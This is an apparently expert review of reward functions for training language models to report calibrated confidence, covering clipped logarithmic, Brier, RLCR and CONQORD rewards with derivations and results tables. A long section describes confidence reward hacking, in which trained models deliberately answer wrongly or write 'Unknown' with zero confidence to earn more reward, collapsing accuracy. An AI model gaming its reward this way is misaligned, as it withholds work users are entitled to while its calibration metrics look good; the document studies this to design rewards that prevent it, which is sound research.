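Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence to lie between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking the logarithm. Tan and colleagues point to an earlier truncated logarithmic score in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966), a paper on testing students. After clipping, the worst possible reward is log 0.001, or about −6.9. All reports from 0.999 to 1 earn the same reward, as do all reports from 0 to 0.001. If the true probability is 0.9995, the reward therefore doesn't favor reporting 0.9995 over 0.999 or 1. The clipped reward is proper everywhere but strictly proper only between the two limits, where the true probability is still the unique best report.

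A slightly different clip rewards exaggeration. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, considers a score that leaves the report unchanged but puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability given to the actual outcome. Reporting 1 then earns 0, the maximum, when the answer is right and about −6.9 when it is wrong. *AlphaBet* proves that the truthful report is no longer optimal near certainty. The formula implies that reporting 1 is best once the true probability exceeds about 0.9973. At 0.998, for example, reporting 1 earns −0.0138 on average, slightly more than the −0.0144 earned by reporting 0.998.

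The formula printed in *Rewarding Doubt* differs from both versions. For a wrong answer, it takes the log of the smaller of 1 − *c* and 0.999, which is log 0 at a confidence of 1. The researchers presumably ran the version described in the text, which clips the confidence at both ends.

Their models wrote confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. On this scale, the clip determines how sure the model should be before it writes 10. All eleven values remain distinguishable because no two fall in the same flat region. Moving from 9 to 10 raises the reward by 0.104 if the answer is right and lowers it by 4.61 if it is wrong, so it increases the expected reward only when *p* is above 0.978. With the Brier reward, the threshold is 0.95, halfway between 0.9 and 1. A model that is 97% sure should therefore write 9 under this logarithmic reward, although 10 is closer. Some avoidance of 10 is thus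 optimal and needn't be a sign of failed training.

The researchers also rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1. A linear rescaling preserves strict propriety, but fitting the extreme values into that range shrinks the differences between ordinary ones. If the rescaling was linear, a confidence of 5 earned 0.80 whether the answer was right or wrong. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 on the 70% question then lowers the expected reward by 0.044 points, compared with 0.08 for a Brier score stretched over the same range. Stating 0.99 lowers it by 0.23, compared with 0.17. The clipped logarithm therefore penalizes moderate misreports less than the rescaled Brier score does, and penalizes only extreme ones more.

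### *Rewarding Doubt* in training

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. In each training step, the model wrote an answer. The question and answer then became fixed input, the model wrote a confidence, and training optimized only the confidence tokens. The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. An output in the wrong format received a reward of −3.

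The answer tokens receive none of the confidence reward, so training doesn't reinforce bad answers for being easy to judge. Training the confidence could still change the answers, because both depend on the same weights, but accuracy on TriviaQA moved by less than two percentage points for every model tested. When Tan and colleagues trained the answer and the confidence together on the plain logarithmic reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets. Even on the easiest third of BigMath, their model was right 0.01% of the time, compared with 95% under the right-or-wrong reward.

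The table compares each model before and after training. Each of the first five rows and the QAMPARI row comes from a separate training run. QAMPARI questions have several answers, each with its own confidence. The CommonsenseQA and MedQA rows show how the first row's model did on multiple-choice questions it had not trained on.

| Model and test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
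|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, QAMPARI | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

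The two Llama models come close to what the derivation predicts. The calibration errors of the three Qwen and Gemma models are too large for the coarse scale to explain. With eleven values and this clip, the best report is never more than about 0.08 from the true probability, so an optimal policy would have an ECE of at most 0.08 on questions like those in training, and all three models exceed this. Their AUCs of around 0.9 show that they had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so replacing each reported number with the actual success rate of the answers given that number would have removed most of the error. The reward favours this correction, but training had not completed it.

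As a baseline, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answers were right. On TriviaQA, the classifier had a lower ECE than the logarithmic reward in all five comparisons, though only slightly for Llama-3-8B (0.019 against 0.023), and a lower AUC in four of them. It transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.48 on CommonsenseQA and 0.21 on MedQA. The logarithmic reward's result on CommonsenseQA is also weak. The model was right 72% of the time, so giving every answer the full confidence score of 10 would have produced an ECE of about 0.28.

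The AUCs on TriviaQA are well above the 0.69 that RLCR reached on HotpotQA, but the models, questions and training methods all differ, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two rewards compare.

### Three rewards for confidence in long texts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the rewards more directly in *LOVEC*. Their models write a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence also grades each sentence from 0 to 10. Dividing both scores by ten gives the confidence *c* and a factuality *f*, which replaces the right-or-wrong outcome. The main reward is based on *f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*), averaged over the sentences. The quadratic alternative uses the squared gap between *c* and *f*, and the linear one uses the absolute gap.

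When each sentence is either right or wrong, the logarithmic and quadratic rewards are strictly proper and the linear reward is not. When factuality is graded, the expected logarithmic and quadratic rewards are highest if the model reports the average grade that its information supports, while the expected linear reward is highest if it reports the median grade. The section on matching confidence to measured accuracy explains why.

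The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on graded examples to teach it the format, then trained it with GRPO on each reward. They tested it on subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection drawn from real chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o for the grading. In the table, "fixed text" means the model rated sentences already written for it, and "own text" means it also wrote the sentences. Calibration error is a version of ECE for graded outcomes, and rank correlation measures how well the confidences order the sentences by factuality.

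| Training | Squared gap, fixed text | Calibration error, fixed text | Rank correlation, fixed text | Squared gap, own text | Calibration error, own text | Rank correlation, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.089 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.55 | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.62 |
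| Linear | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues say the logarithmic reward does better because it is a proper scoring rule and sharply penalizes overconfident errors. The sharper penalty may explain its lead over the quadratic reward, since it changes how fast and how evenly training approaches the optimum. Being proper can't explain that lead, because the quadratic reward has the same optimum. The lead in calibration is large on fixed text but only about 0.01 on the model's own text, and the comparison has no error bars.

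The logarithmic reward in their code is also not exactly proper. After clipping at one in a million and rescaling, the code raises the reward's magnitude to the power 1.5, keeping the sign, to exaggerate good and bad results. Unlike a linear rescaling, this changes which confidence earns the highest expected reward. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being entirely right and a 30% chance of being entirely wrong, the best confidence becomes about 0.72 instead of 0.70. On a scale of whole numbers the model should still write 7, so the distortion is probably too small to matter here.

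*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared the Brier and logarithmic scores on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with grade-school maths. It measured AURC, the error rate among the most confident answers averaged over all cut-offs (lower is better). AURC was 0.011 lower with the logarithmic score (95% interval 0.002 to 0.021), and it was lower in all three training runs. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was no longer statistically significant (adjusted *p*-value 0.11). Together with *LOVEC*, this is modest evidence from small models that the logarithmic score trains somewhat better than the Brier score.

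Zhang and colleagues also examined the probabilities their trained model assigned to different confidence scores. For a false sentence about an AI system called MiniGPT4, the most probable score was 2, followed by 3, 4, 5 and then 1. For the model that had only been fine-tuned, the most probable score was 0, followed by 10. The ordering after reinforcement learning is what we would expect from a reward that falls as the report moves further from the best one, although the paper shows only a few such sentences.

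In *LOVEC*, unlike in *Rewarding Doubt*, the confidence reward also trains the text of the answer. The code adds a small bonus for factual sentences, but a sentence that is certain to be false still gets 31.6 points with a confidence of 0, while one with a 70% chance of being right gets an average of 28.6 with a confidence of 7. Training didn't lead the model to exploit this. Its average factuality was 0.73, the same as after fine-tuning alone, and its answers were about as long as before.

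## Answering wrongly to protect a confidence score

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then forecasts, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the weather. If the reward scores only the forecast, the model can earn a high reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and many of the models in their experiments learned to do it. The *LOVEC* models did not, although they could have earned more reward that way.

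### Break-even points

The Brier score without a bonus is −(*c* − *y*)². If an answer is right with probability *p* and the model honestly reports *p*, the squared gap is (1 − *p*)² with probability *p* and *p*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the average reward is −*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and negative in between. A surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 therefore earns as much as a surely right one with a confidence of 1, and more than any uncertain answer. Even a model that is right 99% of the time does slightly better by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0.

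A bonus of one point for right answers makes trying more attractive. If the Brier term has weight *k*, an honest report earns

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *k* + *kp*).

If the Brier term has a weight *k* above 1, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward until its chance of success, *p*, reaches 1 − 1/*k*. With a weight of 1, as in RLCR, any chance of success makes the expected reward positive. With a weight of 2, the break-even point is one half. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is *p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which becomes positive only above about 0.648. Below the break-even point, writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns more than an honest attempt.

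The table gives the average reward for an honest report. A deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Bonus and Brier (RLCR) | Bonus and doubled Brier | Bonus and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
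| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the doubled Brier term, the average reward is lowest when the model has a 25% chance of being correct, and it rises in both directions from there, so below 25% even a small loss of accuracy raises the reward. A model with a 40% chance on some question would gain by improving to 45%, but it would gain more by giving up. If some rollouts for that question answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 and the others make an honest attempt, the attempts average −0.08 and the refusals earn 0, so the update favours refusing.

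### When a right answer is always worth more

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are free of this problem. They write *f*(*c*) for the reward when the answer is right and *g*(*c*) for the reward when it is wrong, and assume that both functions are smooth. If the true probability is the best report, the slope of the expected reward must be zero at *c* = *p*, so *p* *f*′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*′(*p*) = 0. This has to hold for every *p*, so we can write *c* for *p* and rearrange:

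*f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) = *g*′(*c*)/*c* = *h*(*c*),

where *h* is just a name for the common value. The equation restates the point about rare errors from the previous section: the reward for a wrong answer must fall *c*/(1 − *c*) times as fast as the reward for a right one rises.

The equation guarantees only that the expected reward is flat at the true probability, which could be a minimum. Substituting *h* into the expected reward gives a slope of (*c* − *p*)*h*(*c*). If *h* is negative, the expected reward rises until *c* reaches *p* and then falls, so *p* is the unique best report. Where *h* is zero, different reports tie. A positive *h* would reward moving away from the truth, so the theorem requires that *h* is never positive.

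The conditions so far come from the theory of proper scoring rules, and the remaining one concerns the answer. An honest report has expected reward *p* *f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*), and the equation above makes its slope in *p* equal to *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). Becoming more accurate therefore raises the expected reward exactly when a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one *at the same confidence*. Since *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0).

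Tan and colleagues prove that no report earns more than the honest one, and a better answer never earns less than a worse one, if and only if the reward satisfies the equation, the sign condition on *h* and the comparison at zero. If *h* is negative everywhere, the honest report earns more than any other, and a better answer always earns more than a worse one.

| Reward | *f*(*c*) | *g*(*c*) | *h*(*c*) | *f* − *g* at zero confidence |
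|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier alone | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −2 | −1 |
| RLCR | 2*c* − *c*² | −*c*² | −2 | 0 |
| Bonus and doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | −4 | −1 |
| Bonus and logarithm | 1 + log *c* | log(1 − *c*) | −1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) | minus infinity |

RLCR only just passes. With any more weight on its Brier term, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more expected reward than an honest attempt on some questions. The last row shows why Damani and colleagues limit the general version of their result to bounded scoring rules. A large enough bonus for correctness can always offset a bounded rule's penalty for giving a correct answer zero confidence, but no finite bonus can offset the logarithmic rule's penalty.

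### Forecasters who influence the outcome

The same condition appears in older work on human forecasters. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies forecasters who can affect the event they forecast. A prediction market on terrorist attacks, for example, could let someone profit by helping to cause one. A mechanism is principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts. The paper characterizes every proper scoring rule with this property. When there are only two outcomes and the principal prefers one, the expected score of an honest forecast must never fall as the preferred outcome becomes more likely. If the preferred outcome is a right answer, this means that *f* is never below *g*.

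Shi and colleagues show that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost on the order of *n* times as much as an unrestricted one in the worst case. Reward points in training cost nothing, so a developer can add a bonus freely. But a model can always write a wrong answer, and few people have that much control over the event they are forecasting.

Forecasters can also influence an outcome through somebody else's decision. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an expert who predicts the result of each of several possible actions and is rewarded for accuracy. This gives the expert a reason to steer the decision maker towards the action that is easiest to predict. Hudson shows that zero-sum competition between experts removes this incentive. The remedy doesn't carry over directly to a model that answers questions, because the experts are all judged on the result of one decision,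 while each rollout is judged on its own answer.

### The same rewards built from abstention thresholds

Another way to arrive at the rewards that pass Tan and colleagues' test starts from a quiz they take from Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold announced in advance. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) points on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when *p* exceeds *t*.

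A stated confidence can play this quiz at every threshold at once. A model that states *c* counts as answering wherever the threshold is below *c* and as abstaining everywhere else. If the threshold *t* has weight *w*(*t*), adding up the scores gives

*f*(*c*) = ∫₀*ᶜ* *w*(*t*) d*t* and *g*(*c*) = −∫₀*ᶜ* *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

At each threshold, the model does best by answering if *p* is above it and abstaining if *p* is below it. Stating *c* = *p* does this at every threshold. With the weight 2(1 − *t*), the payoffs integrate to 2*c* − *c*² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* uses the same weighted payoffs for readers with different tolerances for risk.

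Tan and colleagues show that every reward that passes their test is a weighted quiz, with *w*(*c*) = (*c* − 1)*h*(*c*), plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. A developer can therefore choose a reward by deciding how much weight to give each threshold. Equal weight on all thresholds gives *f*(*c*) = *c* and *g*(*c*) = *c* + log(1 − *c*). Tan and colleagues call this reward the Brier-log hybrid and credit it to another 2026 paper, *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues).

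The quiz also helps show the flaw in using the Brier score alone. The Brier reward for a right answer, −(1 − *c*)², equals the quiz payoff 2*c* − *c*² minus one point. The quiz has no penalty for holding back an answer that would have been right. The Brier score does penalize this, and the model loses more of the point the less confident it was. Holding back a wrong answer carries no such penalty, so a model that expects to hold back can avoid the penalty by deliberately answering wrongly. The logarithmic score corresponds to a quiz that weights each threshold *t* by 1/*t*. The total weight on thresholds near zero is then infinite, and so is the penalty for a right answer with a confidence of 0.

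### What the trained models did

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on their small Qwen 2.5 model, training it with each reward for 500 updates on each of four question sets. The most informative set is their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, because its difficulty levels have a clear meaning. Easy questions keep both necessary paragraphs, medium ones keep one and hard ones keep neither. In the table, AUC, ECE and the average squared gap are calculated over all three levels together.

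| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | AUC | ECE | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Bonus and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Bonus and logarithm | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Bonus and logarithm, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
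| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

RLCR matched the accuracy of right-or-wrong training at every difficulty level. With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up mainly where its chances were poor. The logarithmic reward lowered accuracy more, in line with its higher break-even point. The model could get about 63% of the easy questions right but could not tell very well which ones, so many of its honest probabilities probably lay between 0.5 and 0.648. In that range, trying to answer correctly earns a higher expected reward than giving up under the doubled Brier reward, but not under the logarithmic one.

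The calibration measures all improved as the hacking got worse. A developer who compared these models by AUC, ECE or squared gap would choose the one trained with the bonus and logarithm, which is right less than 10% of the time. The average RLCR reward, which also includes accuracy, ranks the models more sensibly, with 0.21 for RLCR, 0.17 for the doubled Brier term and 0.05 for the logarithm.

Tan and colleagues prevented the harm by multiplying the logarithm by 1/log 202, or about 0.19. The reward still fails the test in theory, since log *c* goes to minus infinity as *c* approaches 0, but they didn't allow confidence below 1/202. At that confidence, a right answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns −0.0009, so a right answer still earns more. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of right-or-wrong training on all four sets. The smaller weight also puts less pressure on the confidence,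 which may be why this model's ECE was higher than RLCR's.

### Giving up on everything, or only on some questions

On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled Brier term and the logarithm each reduced accuracy to almost zero despite the bonus. On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA they did little harm.

| Question set | Right-or-wrong | RLCR | Bonus and doubled Brier | Bonus and logarithm |
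|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |

On average, the two sets where the model could answer about two thirds of the questions correctly lie above both break-even points, and the other two lie below. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of trying or giving up, and varied it by question only where it had a clear cue, such as a missing paragraph.

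An optimal policy would decide for each question whether to try for a correct answer, but the BigMath model didn't do this. With the doubled Brier term, it got 32% of the hardest third of problems right, the same as under right-or-wrong training, and its average reward on them was about −0.10. It would have earned more by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 every time. The break-even point shows which behaviour the reward favours, but training doesn't always produce that behaviour.

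Results from two other models support the same reading. Qwen 3 with four billion parameters also gave up selectively on the questions with missing paragraphs. Its abstention rate on hard questions, as judged by a second language model, was 6% after right-or-wrong training, 53% with the doubled Brier term and 66% with the logarithm. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, gave up on 67% of the hard questions with the doubled Brier term but on only 9% with the logarithm, which did not lower its accuracy. The break-even points predict the opposite. The Gemma runs lasted only 60 updates, and Tan and colleagues do not settle exactly when hacking occurs. On DeepMath, Qwen 3 did not collapse under either reward, reaching 69% accuracy with the doubled Brier term and 79% with the logarithm.

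RLCR did less than right-or-wrong training to make Qwen 3 attempt hard questions. After RLCR, the model abstained on 25% of the hard questions, close to the 27% before training, and got 19% of them right, compared with 21% after right-or-wrong training. RLCR gives so little reward for a small chance of success that it probably left the model's existing tendency to abstain in place.

### When giving up is what the developer wants

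"Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is an honest report, and some users would prefer it to a guess. Tan and colleagues show three questions from the last batch of a run with the doubled Brier term. On one, all eight rollouts named the same production company with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7. On another, two rollouts guessed "Hog" with similar confidence, and six wrote "Unknown" or something like it with a confidence of 0. The third question lacked the information needed to answer it, and all eight rollouts gave up. Training counted all these refusals as wrong answers.

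Developers who want this behaviour can control it with a method from Tan and colleagues. The developer starts with a reward that passes the test, chooses a threshold *t*, and subtracts *f*(*t*) from the reward for a right answer and *g*(*t*) from the reward for a wrong one. The true probability remains the best report, but becoming more accurate now raises the expected reward only above *t*. Tan and colleagues describe *t* as the confidence below which abstaining is better than trying.

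If an abstention counts as a wrong answer, as it did in their experiments, the real cut-off is higher than *t*. In RLCR, the subtraction changes the average reward for an honest report from *p*² to (*p* − *t*)². This is lowest when *p* equals *t*, but a deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns *t*², so trying earns more only when *p* is above 2*t*. A developer who wants the model to give up below 30% should therefore set *t* to 0.15. The doubled Brier reward follows the same pattern. It is lowest when *p* is 0.25, and trying earns more than deliberate failure only when *p* is above 0.5.

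### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Every reward with a negative *h* and a non-negative gap at zero confidence has the same optimum, but the penalty for missing it varies. The size of *h* at a given confidence determines the penalty for an error there. RLCR has a constant *h*, so it penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. Tan and colleagues constructed a family called Overconfidence-*k*, in which *h* is larger in magnitude at low confidences and overstatement carries a smaller penalty, and a mirror family called Underconfidence-*k*. As *k* grows, Overconfidence-*k* approaches the right-or-wrong reward and Underconfidence-*k* approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

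The table shows how much two misreports lower the expected reward when the true probability is 0.7. It then gives average confidence minus accuracy after training, where positive numbers mean overconfidence. "Missing paragraphs" refers to the modified HotpotQA.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.5 | Cost of stating 0.9 | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, missing paragraphs | Qwen 3, missing paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
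| Right-or-wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to produce more overconfident models. The trend is clear in the first two rows, but from Overconfidence-4 onwards, Qwen 2.5 shows no steady trend, and Qwen 3 was slightly more overconfident with the hybrid than with RLCR. Weak penalties, rather than the rewards' lean toward overconfidence, may explain the clear part of the trend. All the models started out very overconfident, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes the misreports in the table, in either direction, only about a tenth as much as RLCR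 does, so a model could stay overconfident because the reward hardly corrects it.

Passing the test did not always protect accuracy either. A better answer always scores higher under both RLCR and the hybrid, but on DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 41% accuracy with RLCR and only 26% with the hybrid. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence lead an overconfident model to favour its low-confidence outputs early in training. These are right less often, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from. The hybrid also gives little reward for modest success. An answer with an honest confidence of 20% receives about 0.02 points on average, half as much as under RLCR.

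Chance affected some of these runs. In several early attempts on the questions with missing paragraphs, including one with RLCR, average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of updates while accuracy kept improving. In one example, the model wrote that its answer came straight from the source text, then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think that the model wrongly used a scale from 0 to 10, and that training reinforced the error because lower numbers received higher rewards at the time. They repeated the runs from the same starting model and reported the repeats, most of which did not have the problem.

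## The order-preserving reward of CONQORD

Computing the Brier and logarithmic rewards requires knowing whether an answer is right. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. That model's score has no fixed relation to a probability. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *When to Trust LLMs* that no gold standard for confidence exists in this setting, and they required only that better responses come with higher confidence. Their method, CONQORD, introduced the order-preserving reward.

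Write *cᵢ* for the confidence stated in rollout *i* and *Rᵢ* for its quality score. Tao and colleagues' criterion is that, for any two rollouts, *cᵢ* ≤ *cⱼ* exactly when *Rᵢ* ≤ *Rⱼ*. Their reward compares a rollout with all the others in the batch:

*Aᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* (*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*)(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*).

If one response has a score of 3 and a confidence of 0.9, and another has a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.4, the pair adds (3 − 1) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1 point to the ordering term *Aᵢ* of each response. If the two confidences were swapped, the pair would subtract 1 point instead. The full reward is *Rᵢ* + α*Aᵢ*, where α is the weight of the ordering term and was 0.4 in the main experiments.

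### A cut-off at the batch average

Replacing the quality score with correctness, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, makes this reward comparable to the earlier ones. Suppose that for one answer in a batch of 32 rollouts, 20 of the other 31 answers are right and 11 are wrong. If the answer is right, only the comparisons with the 11 wrong answers count, and raising its confidence by 0.1 adds 1.1 points to the reward. If it is wrong, only the comparisons with the 20 right answers count, and the same increase subtracts 2 points. Raising the confidence therefore increases the expected reward if the answer's chance of being right is above 20/31, or about 0.65. Each further increase has the same effect, so the best report is 1 above this cut-off and 0 below it.

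In general, the expected reward is a straight line in *cᵢ*. For a batch of *n* rollouts, its slope is

Σ*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*) = *n*(*pᵢ* − *p̄*),

where *pᵢ* is the answer's chance of being right and *p̄* is the average chance in the batch. The table works this out for two batches of four.

| Batch | Chance of being right | Expected gain from stating 1 instead of 0 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
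| Harder (average 0.55) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 |
| | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Easier (average 0.75) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best confidence to report is 1 in the harder batch and 0 in the easier one. The honest report, 0.6, is best in neither, so the reward is not proper. The best reports also do not strictly preserve order. In the harder batch, answers with 90% and 60% chances of being right get the same confidence, which violates Tao and colleagues' own criterion. Honest reports would satisfy the criterion but get a lower reward.

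Shared credit gives the same result. Each pair appears in the rewards of both its members, so a change in *cᵢ* changes the batch total in the same direction as *Aᵢ* and by exactly twice as much. In the harder batch, honest reports earn an expected total of 2.0 points, while the reports 1, 1, 0, 0 earn 3.2.

The reward of plus or minus *c* points has the same flaw, with a fixed cut-off of one half. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses a closely related rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper. The plus-or-minus-*c* reward also fails the condition that Tan and colleagues derived for proper rewards, because its slopes are constant.

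The policy has no access to the rest of the batch, so its best report depends on the average cut-off over many batches, which is its overall accuracy on the training questions. This cut-off rises as training makes the model more accurate. A model that is right 24% of the time gets the highest expected reward by stating 1 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, while a model that is right 75% of the time gets it by stating 0 for an answer with a 70% chance.

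### What the reward leaves out of the Brier score

The order-preserving reward, summed over a batch, equals 2*n*² times the covariance between confidence and correctness, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. For a given set of right and wrong answers, this covariance is proportional to the average confidence on the right answers minus the average confidence on the wrong ones. Medical researchers call this difference the "discrimination slope", for example in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*.

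Covariance is also one part of the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) restates Yates's result that this score equals the variance of the confidences, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice the covariance, plus the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy. The order-preserving reward keeps only the covariance, so it does not penalize confidences that are spread too widely or whose average differs from the accuracy.

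In the earlier example of twenty attempts, the average chance of being right is 70%, so the order-preserving reward favours stating 1 for the ten checked answers and 0 for the ten unchecked ones.

| Reports | Variance of confidence | Variance of outcomes | Twice the covariance | Squared difference of averages | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
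| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The extreme reports more than double the covariance, but their variance grows by even more, so the squared gap gets worse. AUC is 0.74 in both rows because the two groups are in the same order.

The reward also depends only on differences between confidences, so adding the same amount to every confidence in a batch leaves every reward unchanged. For example, if a batch has confidences between 0.1 and 0.3, the rewards are the same when each confidence is raised by 0.6, to between 0.7 and 0.9.

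### When quality is a learned score

With the learned score that CONQORD uses, the best report is 1 for a response whose expected score is above the batch average and 0 for one below it. Which responses are above the average depends on how scores compare across questions, which the score's training does not determine. Tao and colleagues trained the quality model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a loss that uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave this loss unchanged, but it could move all those responses above the cut-off. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only rollouts for the same question.

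The reward formula uses the size of the score differences as well as their order, although Tao and colleagues describe the reward as robust to outliers because it preserves order. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5 and the best reports are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Changing the last score to −10 keeps the order the same but lowers the average to −1, which raises the best report for the third response from 0 to 1.

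The score also reflects what people prefer, not necessarily what is true. The training data was Helpful & Harmless, a collection of human preferences between responses. Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that the method requires such data and does not address factual calibration.

### The side effect on answers

Before CONQORD, Tao and colleagues tried a simpler method on Meta's LLAMA-2 7B. They attached a confidence of 0.9 or 0.1 to each response in a set of preference pairs. They labeled good responses with 0.9 and bad ones with 0.1 as preferred, and the opposite combinations as rejected. They trained a reward model on these examples and used it to train the language model. ECE fell, but so did accuracy, on both question sets they tested. The method treated a bad response with low confidence as preferred, just like a good one with high confidence, so it had the same weakness as a Brier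 score without a bonus for right answers.

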